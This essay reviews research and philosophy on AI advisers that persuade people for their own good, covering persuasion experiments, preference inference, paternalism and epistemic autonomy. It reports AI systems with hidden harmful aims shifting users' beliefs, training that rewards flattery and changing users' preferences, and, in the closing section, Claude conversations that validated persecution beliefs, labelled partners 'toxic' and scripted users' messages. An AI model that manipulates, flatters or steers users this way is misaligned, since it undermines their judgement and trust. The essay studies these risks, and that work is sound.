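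In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants make an actual choice among five books. By chance, 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book. The share who did so ranged from 22.4 per cent in the condition with the weakest effect to 61.1 per cent when a chatbot tried to persuade them. According to Greubel and colleagues, openly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect.

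It may be harder for an AI to influence people for their own good than against their interests. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people who asked an AI for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and work. When the AI had a hidden harmful aim, such as making users dependent on it or getting them to spend more, users' beliefs moved about 10 points in that direction. When its hidden aim was to benefit users, their beliefs did not move measurably towards it.

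Shen and colleagues think people may already have agreed with the beneficial aims, which left little room for change. The comparison is also uneven, because some of the well-meaning versions presented several points of view or encouraged users to rely on other people, which are gentle forms of influence. Still, the result is a reason for caution about applying figures from political persuasion to an adviser designed to help. If an adviser got a procrastinator to do what she already believed in, an experiment that measured only her beliefs would show no effect.

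### Why the effects may shrink outside experiments

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade but doubts that this will make as much difference as some people claim. In most experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a real campaign first has to get their attention. He thinks getting attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs 48 to 75 dollars per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, which is cheaper than the 100 dollars for traditional campaigning, but not drastically so.

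The researchers who ran the debating experiments have similar doubts. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political chatbot for that long without being paid. The researchers add that messages tend to differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so a doctor whom a patient has trusted for years might still persuade better than an AI.

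These arguments apply less well to an adviser than to a political campaign. Someone who asks for advice has already given the adviser their attention, and may come back every week. Settled views are still hard to shift, but the measured effects mostly come from one or a few conversations with an unfamiliar system. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would keep a change of mind from fading or make it larger.

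## How an adviser could know a principal's long-term interest

If a chatbot can steer savers to a good investment or a bad one, an adviser that persuades people for their own good has to know what is good for them. It can ask them, but people give different answers at different times. It can also watch what they choose, but some of those choices may be the mistakes it is supposed to help them avoid.

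### Four reasons for the same delay

Suppose starting the tablets lowers the blood pressure patient's well-being by 6 units that day and raises it by 10 units later. She puts off starting them, and at least four explanations could account for the delay.

- She is present-biased and gives everything that isn't immediate half its weight.
- She cares less about her later years than about the present, and always has. She would make the same choice in advance and doesn't regret it.
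- She distrusts the forecast and expects only half the promised benefit.
- She has a reason she hasn't mentioned. She lifts her mother out of bed every morning, and a dizzy spell could injure them both, so starting would really cost her 11.

| Reason for the delay | Value of starting today | Value today of starting next month |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 |
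| Less concern for later years | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 − 6) = −0.5 |
| Distrust of the forecast | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |
| Her mother | 10 − 11 = −1 | −1, or 4 if her mother has moved out by then |

Asking the patient to commit to a later date helps a little, because she would agree only if she is present-biased or is waiting for her mother to move into a care home. But these two cases are hard to tell apart. If the care home keeps postponing the mother's place, the patient will say "next month" six times and be right to wait each time. An adviser that mistook this for weakness of will and pressed her to start could get someone hurt.

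Watching her for longer may not help either. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study someone who decides in each period whether to do a task before a deadline, when the net benefit of doing it varies at random. They prove that a person who hasn't yet done the task becomes more likely to do it as the deadline approaches. They also prove that any record in which that likelihood never falls could come from a person with any degree of present bias, including none, if the net benefit varies in the right way and she foresees her bias either fully or not at all. A patient who starts in the seventh month may have no bias and have waited for a convenient week, or she may have a strong bias and have met an exceptionally convenient one. To tell which, the adviser would have to know how convenient her weeks tended to be.

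### Inferring goals from biased choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. Most of these methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. If a man smokes every day but wishes he could quit, an adviser using such a method may conclude that he wants to smoke.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a program that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and present bias together. They tested it on people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets. One walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The program therefore infers either that she chooses very erratically or that she slightly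 prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation might.

Evans and colleagues also gave the program a record of three lunches, in which the same walker bought doughnuts twice and ate at the café once. Her choices alone suggest that she prefers doughnuts, but the program put the probability that she prefers the café at 59 per cent. Of 50 people who saw the same record, 54 per cent agreed. Both figures are close to 50 per cent. Agreement with human guesses is also a weak test, because the guesses may be wrong, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better one. When observers didn't know what a walker believed, they favoured simpler explanations over present bias, for example that she hadn't heard of the nearer branch. An adviser should probably also check for such explanations before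 inferring present bias.

Even an adviser that knows exactly how a person discounts the future may be unable to infer her goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a gym example much like Laibson's. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step later is 30. A woman who gives full weight to what happens now, half to the next step and a third to the one after would plan to exercise but go home once she got to the gym.

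Now suppose that she foresees this and never joins. Another person, who would get a benefit of only 10 from exercise, never joins either. They behave identically, but if every cost and benefit had full weight, the plan would be worth 13 to her and −7 to the other person. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in a way that can reverse their plans, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to identify the best course for them. It also isn't clear what "best" means here, since the woman's preference at the gym differs from her preference an hour earlier.

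### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

These methods at least assume that the adviser knows what kind of bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns the goal into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner that connects them, so all of the following fit the patient's record:

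- She wants to avoid a stroke, and she is present-biased.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing at all and acts from fixed habits.
- She wants to have a stroke, and she is systematically bad at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. The explanations that she is perfectly rational or that she wants nothing are among the simplest possible. The explanation that she wants a stroke is about as simple as the sensible one, because it just reverses both the goal and the planner. They also argue, without fully proving it, that the sensible explanation is complicated, since it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

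Nobody thinks the patient wants a stroke. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions people share about what others want and what counts as a mistake, not all of which come from observation. An adviser needs such assumptions too, and several are reasonable. It can assume that nearly everyone wants to avoid a stroke and, like the program in the lunch study, that biases take a few known forms. It can also treat what people say about their choices, such as regret at another wasted month, as evidence of what they want. This last assumption is riskier, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

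It also helps to know how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he will win. Knowing her reasoning would show which she wants, since the call is the same either way. The patient's adviser can't observe her reasoning directly, but it can ask what she was thinking about when she last decided to wait. If she answers "my mother", the adviser learns more than it would from watching her delay for another six months.

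### Four standards for the long-term interest

An adviser that understood all the patient's motives would still have to decide which of them to serve. There are four obvious candidates.

An adviser could infer a principal's long-term interest from the plan she made in advance. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on AI systems that owe their users a duty of loyalty, suggests that correcting inconsistencies over time may be a good role for an adviser. But people sometimes plan for a life they turn out to dislike. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it. If the assistant followed his original plan, it would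 keep him writing anyway.

The adviser could instead rely on her judgment afterwards, when she knows how things turned out. But by then the dizzy weeks will be long past and she may give them too little weight, which is the opposite bias. She also won't know whether the tablets made a difference, because they prevent a stroke or heart attack in 3 people out of 100, and for the other 97 the outcome is the same with or without them.

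A principal's stated goals are easier to work with, because she can correct the adviser if it misunderstands them. But they are often vague and can conflict with each other. For example, her hopes for retirement conflict with her hopes for a busy year at work.

The most demanding standard is reflective endorsement, the approval the principal would give after informed and unpressured thought. It allows for second thoughts about a bad plan and for goals she hasn't put into words. But nobody can observe that approval, so the adviser has to predict it, and a confident adviser may predict that she would agree with its own view.

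All four standards probably favour the tablets for the patient whose only obstacle is present bias, so an adviser can be fairly confident in cases like this. When the standards disagree, the adviser needs a reason to prefer one of them.

### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. A common approach, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls "preference purification", is to treat some of the choices as mistakes and ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. These conditions come from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*. A present-biased patient with complete self-control would start her tablets tonight, so on this approach she really prefers to start.

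Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid claims about what underlies a person's choices. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another only if she never picks the other when both are available, whatever the timing or wording of the question. The patient prefers starting when asked in advance and prefers waiting when asked on the day, so their criterion ranks neither option above the other. They note that some people would trust the advance choice because it is free of temptation, and others the choice on the day because people properly appreciate rewards only in the moment. The choices alone can't settle this dispute. An analyst may discard some choices, such as those made under manipulation or confusion, but has to justify doing so.

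The criterion still supports some recommendations. If she prefers a low first dose to a full one whenever anybody asks, the adviser can safely recommend the low dose. But the adviser can't claim that her choices show she should start today.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that purification relies on the idea of a perfectly rational person inside a psychological shell. Economists treat this inner person's preferences as the real ones, but nobody has explained what psychology would produce those preferences. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Neither figure has to be a mistake, even though the gap looks irrational. In the snack experiment that Laibson cites, workers choosing snacks for the following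 week picked unhealthy ones more often late in the afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, than just after lunch. Again, there may be no fact about which snack they truly preferred.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity, choosing the more expensive tariff is a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing.

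Hausman defended purification in *On the Econ within* (2016), questioning the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification doesn't need an inner rational person if rationality is judged by how a person's attitudes fit together. An adviser could then point out that the patient's wish to avoid a stroke doesn't fit with putting off the tablets indefinitely, which seems fair. But the patient could remove the conflict either by starting the tablets or by deciding that the risk doesn't bother her so much, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer either.

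The objection is weaker when a patient keeps saying that she wants to start than when someone has never thought about the question. A 40-year-old may have no settled view on how much of her income her 80-year-old self should have. An adviser can help her form one, but it shouldn't claim to be reporting a preference she already had.

### When advice changes what people want

Another difficulty is that an adviser that helps someone form a view also affects the standard by which people will judge it. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which an AI system can influence how a person's state of mind changes, and they compare eight ways of scoring the system's success.

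An invented example shows how the scores can differ. Each month for six months, an adviser can either press the patient about her health or stay quiet. She starts out easy-going, and in that state she rates a month of pressing at −2. A month of pressing makes her health-minded for the following month, when she rates pressing at +1. A quiet month makes her easy-going again. She rates a quiet month at 0 in either state.

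| Whose judgement counts | Score for pressing all six months | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each month as it comes | −2 + 5 × 1 = 3 | Presses |
| Hers at the end | 6 × 1 = 6 | Presses |
| Hers at the start | 6 × (−2) = −12 | Stays quiet |
| The one she would have had without an adviser | 6 × (−2) = −12 | Stays quiet |
| Hers in each month, if the adviser may not change it | Ruled out | Stays quiet |
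| Hers this month, ignoring the future | −2 | Stays quiet |
| That of one state of mind, picked as the right one | −12 or 6 | Depends on the pick |
| Both states of mind, neither worse off than with silence | −12 and 6 | Stays quiet |

The standards that allow the adviser to press the principal also reward it for changing her, because pressing meets those standards only by making her care about her health. Judging by her initial view has its own problem, although it seems safer. If she had cared about her health from the start, the adviser would have to keep pressing her forever and change her back if she ever lost interest.

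Most people would probably want the adviser to help this patient. But the same numbers could describe an adviser that can feed her conspiracy theories each month, which she dislikes at first and then comes to want. This is close to Carroll and colleagues' example of a man called Bob. Most people would want the adviser to leave her alone in this case, but every line of the table comes out the same. So a rule based only on ratings can't allow the help and forbid the harm. It also matters how the adviser changed her mind, for instance whether it gave her true reasons or wore her down.

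Some cautious standards would forbid even informing. In this model a state of mind includes beliefs as well as wishes, so an adviser that may not change it can't tell the patient how soon the dizziness passes. The standard in the last row is more permissive. It allows any influence that leaves her no worse off as she would judge it in either state of mind. In both states, she might well welcome being told about the dizziness. But when her judgements in the two states differ sharply, this standard often leaves nothing the adviser is allowed to do.

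Carroll and colleagues think that a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, resembles judging an answer by what people think after reading it. That would reward a chatbot for winning raters over by flattery or by hiding information. They think help is still possible, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts.

### Approval that the adviser helped to produce

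Reflective endorsement may not solve this, even though it counts only approval that follows informed and unpressured thought. The patient may do most of her thinking with the adviser. If the adviser chooses the facts she considers, the questions she asks herself and the objections she hears, it has partly produced her approval.

Suppose an adviser persuades 100 patients to take the tablets, and a year later 90 are glad it did. Another adviser persuades 100 similar patients that they don't need the tablets, and 90 are glad too. Each developer could publish its figure as proof that its adviser serves people's considered interests, though at least one of the advisers has given most of its patients bad advice. Approval is good evidence only if people withhold it when the advice is bad. The debating experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, since participants felt they had learned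 as much from false claims as from true ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a simple version of the same loop, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. They suggest that a system overrides a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where her choices serve those goals badly. This definition would cover the advertisements, but applying it would require already knowing her goals. It also counts failing to make someone rational as overriding her goals, so it would give a system a reason to take decisions away from anyone with a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

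This circularity can be reduced. Before the adviser says anything, the patient could write down what would later convince her that starting the tablets was a mistake. A developer could also ask people who have never used the adviser to judge its advice. Neither gives her a point of view free of influence, but nobody has one. Her doctor, her brother and the newspapers all affect what she thinks about tablets, but they sometimes disagree, which gives her something to reflect on. She would lose that if all her information and opinions came from a single adviser.

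### Whose interest the water board serves

The water board's adviser has to decide whose interest it is serving before it can ask what that interest is. Suppose the town has sold part of the utility to investors, and replacing the mains costs 6 in total and brings benefits worth 10. The table below shows how the costs and benefits are divided. In the last column, the board borrows, so future residents repay 3 of the 5 that present customers would otherwise pay. The figures are invented and ignore interest on the loan.

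| Group | Pays | Gains | Net result | Net result with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present customers | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Future residents | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Everyone | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Without the loan, an adviser serving present customers would recommend deferring, one serving future residents would urge the board to start, and one serving shareholders would have no preference. All three could agree on the forecast and have no bias to correct.

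The standards that might settle the patient's case don't apply well to the board. The board's "earlier self" was a different set of members, and its "later self" will answer to voters who may not have been born yet. Its past votes show what the members had reason to do, which may differ from what serves the utility's purpose. Its published promise of a reliable supply is a better guide, but leaves unspecified who is covered and for how long.

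An adviser could look for the answer in the law or the utility's founding documents, or ask the town council. Until someone with the authority to decide does, the adviser would do better to report the result for each group separately than to announce what is in "the board's long-term interest". It can also look for plans like the loan, which leaves no group worse off than deferring would. Such a plan isn't always available. If lenders refused, the board would have to decide how much a future resident's 6 counts against a present customer's 2, and a better forecast of burst pipes wouldn't help it decide.

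## Objections to honest persuasion from paternalism and epistemic autonomy

Suppose an adviser tells only the truth, says openly that it wants to change the mind of the person it advises, and is right about where each choice leads and what that person would want on reflection. Few real advisers could meet all these conditions, but assuming them sets aside objections about lies and mistakes. Even this adviser might treat people as unable to run their own lives, or leave them with true beliefs they cannot check.

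### What Mill's principle forbids

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from this principle.

Mill gave several reasons for opposing paternalism. People usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else, and care more about how their lives go, so outsiders who interfere tend to get it wrong. That argument doesn't apply to an adviser we have assumed to be right. But Mill also thought that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, improve only with use, and someone whose adviser talks her into every good decision may get little practice in making good decisions herself.

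Mill still didn't object to persuasion. He thought a person's own good was a fine reason to argue or plead with him, and that others could press advice on him unasked, provided he made the final decision. In course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the anti-paternalist position likewise permits informing and persuading people but not requiring them to act. By that standard, the adviser may tell the patient with high blood pressure to start her tablets on Friday, and may repeat the advice next week.

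The principle protects the water board even less, because customers bear most of the consequences when the board delays. An adviser that argues for new pipes on the customers' behalf may be overstepping its role, but it isn't being paternalistic towards the board.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and there is time to talk, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism describes a version in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him.

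The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would interfere with conduct that endangers only the person himself if it is substantially nonvoluntary, for instance because he doesn't know the facts. A soft paternalist would also interfere briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. A hard paternalist would go further and override an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may go no further than soft paternalism.

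If the patient thought the dizziness lasted for months, a soft paternalist would want someone to correct her. Once she understands the figures, her delay is voluntary unless present bias makes it less so. Feinberg counted powerful passions such as rage, and gripping moods such as depression, as reducing voluntariness, but not wanting to feel dizzy tomorrow is much milder than rage. If it made her choice nonvoluntary, ordinary temptations would do the same to most decisions about food, exercise and money, and soft paternalism would permit nearly as much interference as hard paternalism.

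A soft paternalist should therefore leave the decision to her, as an adviser that only argues already does. But Feinberg's distinction still limits how long the adviser can claim to be checking that she understands. The adviser can ask her what she thinks the tablets do and correct any mistakes. After that, it is arguing with an informed adult and needs another justification for continuing.

### When offering reasons is disrespectful

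Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that someone can act paternalistically just by offering good reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, a dissertation that partly disagrees with Tsai, describes Tsai's main example. Several law schools and doctoral programmes in philosophy have accepted Claire, and she has a month to choose. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will consider everything she should. He immediately presents her with income statistics, job placement data and testimonials about both professions. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to changing his mind.

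Tsai thinks Peter wrongs Claire even if everything he says is true and relevant. Tsai gives three reasons, which together are enough to make persuasion paternalistic: Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence, he lets her see that distrust, and he intrudes before she has had a chance to think for herself. As a result, her decision is less fully her own, whatever she decides.

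An AI adviser could easily cut short a person's thinking much as Peter did, because it can produce a complete case within seconds of hearing about a choice. It would have done so if it had presented that case on the day the doctor first offered her the tablets. But after eighteen months and six postponements, she had clearly had time to think.

Tsai also distinguishes between distrusting someone's judgement and distrusting her will. Galley illustrates the difference with a man called Tim, whose family confronts him about his drinking. They doubt that he will stop by himself, but they trust him to recognise that he ought to. The patient already thinks she should start the tablets, so if an adviser presses her, that implies doubt only about her will. She probably shares that doubt by now, which makes it less insulting.

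Advice can also come too late, or from the wrong person. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, imagine Bertha, who is unexpectedly pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion, and Alice, an acquaintance with strong views and good arguments. A close friend might properly offer an unrequested opinion, but Alice may have no standing to. Mitchell and Douglas think her arguments are even more disrespectful if she waits until Bertha has decided and booked an appointment, because offering them then implies that Bertha has already got it wrong. Doing so may also leave Bertha doubting her ability to make decisions at all.

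It is unclear what standing an AI adviser has to persuade people. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, argues that a friend may do things that would be wrong for a stranger, such as hiding someone's cigarettes, because friends share a history, know each other well and are vulnerable to each other. He also thinks paternalism is usually less insulting from institutions than from individuals. An in-law who tells you to save more money singles you out, while an official who says that Americans need to save more does not. An AI adviser speaks directly to the patient and may know a great deal about her, but she knows little about it, and it has nothing at stake in the relationship. On this reasoning, it has less excuse than a friend for pressing her, and it singles her out more than a public health poster does.

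Someone might reply that software can't insult a user, because it has no opinion of her. If so, her complaint about distrust would be against the developers who designed the adviser on the assumption that users can't manage by themselves. Her complaint about intrusion would remain, since an adviser without opinions can still crowd out her own thinking.

### How far Tsai's argument reaches

Galley replies that each of Tsai's conditions comes in degrees. Nobody tries to persuade someone they think has reasoned perfectly, so all persuasion involves a little distrust. Peter would have done nothing wrong if he had tentatively mentioned one useful article he thought Claire might have missed and listened to her answer. Galley puts much of the blame on Peter's refusal to consider Claire's reasons, which suggests he doesn't regard her as an equal.

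An adviser could meet this standard by raising the point the patient seems to have missed, saying that the decision is hers, and changing its recommendation when she gives it a good reason. A developer could test this by telling the adviser that she has to lift her mother every morning. It should then stop recommending a Friday start until somebody else can do the lifting, rather than give another argument for Friday, as Peter would.

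*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, accepts that persuasion can be disrespectful but offers a simpler explanation, that objectionable persuasion goes against the person's will. An adviser can act on this more easily, because it can recognise a request to drop the subject but can't see whether someone feels insulted. It could also argue hard with someone who had asked it to, even if it seriously doubted her judgement. The case is harder when a patient neither invites the argument nor objects to it. On Tsai's view the adviser may already be wronging her, while on the comment's view that depends on what she wants but hasn't said.

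### What silence can cost

Keeping quiet can be disrespectful too. Galley describes David, a professor on his way to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation. In a diner he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has his arguments ready, but he decides that she is a lost cause and says nothing. Galley thinks David treats her as something to be managed instead of someone to reason with. He argues that people have a moral obligation, though not an absolute one, not to give up on persuading someone merely because they distrust the other person's ability to reason. David would be free to say nothing if he were simply tired or short of time.

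Galley writes about moral and political disagreements, but the argument seems to apply to advice too. An adviser that gives everybody only information makes no judgement about anyone. If it argued with the users it considered clever and gave the rest a list of figures, it would be treating the rest as David treats Rebecca.

Silence can also leave people in danger they don't appreciate, and the law requires doctors to warn patients in some such cases. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a woman who died of cervical cancer at 30. Her doctor said he had recommended a smear test, but she never had one. The court held that a doctor must tell a patient who declines a recommended test about the important risks of declining. But the duty ends once she understands those risks, and the doctor doesn't have to persuade her to have the test.

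A duty to warn therefore supports telling the patient about her risk of a stroke and pointing out that she has already postponed the tablets six times. It gives the adviser no reason to repeat this every week. The first warning may tell her something new, but by the seventh she already knows everything it says, so it only pressures her.

Regret is a better reason to keep pressing her. If she has a stroke at 66, she may ask the adviser why it accepted "next month" when it expected her to say the same a month later. Tsai notes that writers on paternalism usually consider how much is at stake and how impaired the person's judgement is. The stakes with the tablets are real but moderate, since most women who took them would risk the side effects and gain nothing. The case for pressing her would be much stronger if she had chest pains and didn't want to call an ambulance.

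### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people make predictable mistakes in pursuing their own goals, and that leaving them to suffer the results is a poor way of respecting them. She concludes that a government may compel people for their own good, for example by banning cigarettes, if their choice would defeat their own long-term ends, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available. She thinks gentle steering manipulates people and often fails, so she doesn't regard it as the respectful alternative.

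In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein gives the usual reply from defenders of nudges, that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons. He adds that supporters of nudging might also accept bans and mandates where the evidence is very strong, as it may be for trans fats and seatbelts.

Part of Conly's case for letting governments force people to look after themselves depends on features of legislation, so it may not justify an adviser's persuasion, even though arguing with people is milder than forcing them. Legislators debate a ban in public, it applies to everyone, and voters can have it repealed. An adviser singles out one person and argues in private. Honest persuasion may also fail Conly's test of effectiveness, since the effect of a single conversation probably wouldn't last through years of daily tablets.

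Her argument does make it hard to assume that non-interference is harmless. Shops, employers and advertisers will keep giving people reasons to choose the short-term option. If the adviser alone holds back, people may hear only that side.

### True beliefs that people can't assess

Suppose the adviser persuades the water board to approve the new pipes, and the board is right to do so. At a public meeting, a resident asks why the utility has to replace 8 kilometres of pipe a year instead of 5. One member voted for the programme because the adviser had an answer to everything he said, but he can't remember the answers and couldn't have judged them anyway. His belief is true, but he can't defend it and wouldn't recognise new evidence against it.

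Mill thought that a person who can't answer objections to a true opinion holds it as a kind of prejudice. This danger seems greater when one tireless, better-informed speaker supplies all the arguments, especially since participants in the debating experiments were bad at noticing an AI's errors.

People already rely on doctors and engineers whose work they can't check, and they are often right to. In an invented example, a woman faces 100 decisions with two options each, and her adviser recommends the better option in 98 of them. If she always follows the advice, she gets 98 right. If she judges each recommendation for herself, she catches half of the bad ones but also rejects 5 per cent of the good ones, so she gets only about 94 right.

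| Decisions in which the adviser is right | Right if she always follows it | Right if she judges for herself |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 98 | 94 |
| 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 80 | 80 | 86 |

A woman who thinks for herself instead of just following her adviser makes about four fewer good decisions in 100 if the adviser is very good, but six more if it is mediocre. She can't tell which kind she has unless she or somebody else keeps checking. If an update lowered the adviser's accuracy from 98% to 80%, a woman who had stopped judging its advice would keep following it and make six fewer good decisions in 100 than she would have made using her own judgement. If many people relied on the same adviser, they would all make the same mistakes at the same time.

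Galley denies that persuasion as such takes away people's control over their beliefs. A persuader wants the listener to appreciate why the reasons support the conclusion, so if the listener merely defers, the persuasion has failed. He sees the danger in an "authoritative air", such as offering reasons and then telling the listener to stop arguing and think about them. This distinction is useful, but the board member's vote doesn't show whether he understood the case or merely deferred. To find out, the adviser would have to ask him to explain it in his own words.

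Giving people more reasons may not protect their autonomy either. *The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment on decisions at work in which AI explanations reduced participants' sense of autonomy, although their attitudes to AI remained positive. The effect disappeared among participants aged about 23 to 25, so it may not be general. People can also feel less in control while understanding more. Still, an adviser shouldn't assume that a longer explanation leaves people freer. The philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes that AI systems instead ask questions that help people reason for themselves.

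### Epistemic paternalism and its defenders

Some philosophers think it can be right to interfere with how people form their beliefs. Bondy (2024) describes epistemic paternalism roughly as interfering in other people's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit, so that they end up with better beliefs. He argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic in this way.

Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 article, *Epistemic Paternalism*. One of his examples is the law of evidence. American judges often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors might give them too much weight. Nobody asks the jurors whether they want this protection, but they may reach more accurate verdicts because of it. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), adds that people can't be relied on to correct their own biases, because they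 tend to think they are less biased than others. Inviting doctors to use a statistical formula that predicts better than they do won't help much if each doctor thinks the formula's advantage doesn't apply to him. Ahlstrom-Vij would sometimes require them to use it, provided there is good evidence that the people affected will end up with more accurate beliefs.

These arguments could justify an adviser leaving out a frightening but unrepresentative story about the tablets. They give less support to pressing the patient, because epistemic paternalism aims at accurate beliefs and hers are already accurate. Rules of evidence also have safeguards that a private conversation lacks. They are public, judges apply them in front of lawyers for both sides, and a higher court can correct mistakes.

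In *Bad Beliefs* (2022) and earlier articles, Neil Levy argues that some nudges work by giving people reasons rather than by bypassing their reason. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is in effect recommending the plan, and an employee who stays in it may be responding sensibly to that recommendation. Following such recommendations is often rational because nobody can investigate everything.

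By the same reasoning, a patient could infer from a seventh reminder about her tablets that the adviser considers them important. This works only if the adviser repeats important advice more often than trivial advice. If it also reminds her seven times about flossing, she learns nothing from the repetition. Levy's argument also depends on hints being reliable, and a chatbot that a company funds to promote its products can give the same hints as an honest adviser. The argument is therefore a good defence of trusting reliable advisers, but it doesn't explain how to recognise one.

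### How often real conversations put people's judgement at risk

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this problem in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. They used a tool designed to protect users' privacy and rated conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, or to lead users to hand over value judgements or actions that ought to express their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince him that the forest is scrubland, pressure him into ranking the economy above nature, or write a public comment for him that doesn't say what he thinks.

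Even the most common kind of severe case, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treated as a risk factor and not as a harm in itself. At a rate of one in 1,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a week would still have 100,000 severe cases a week. The problems were concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, where people are also likely to want advice about their long-term interests.

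In some conversations the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others it declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users asked it to write every message to a romantic interest, and it supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. A few who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

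Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed. They also tested a model that developers use to score answers during training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

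These figures measure risk more than harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gives them access that outsiders lack but also an interest in the result. Much of what they found was flattery, which an honest adviser would avoid. The scripts and verdicts are more relevant to honest advice, because a verdict can be correct and a script can be well written. The AI decided for many of these users because they asked it to, not because it pushed them.

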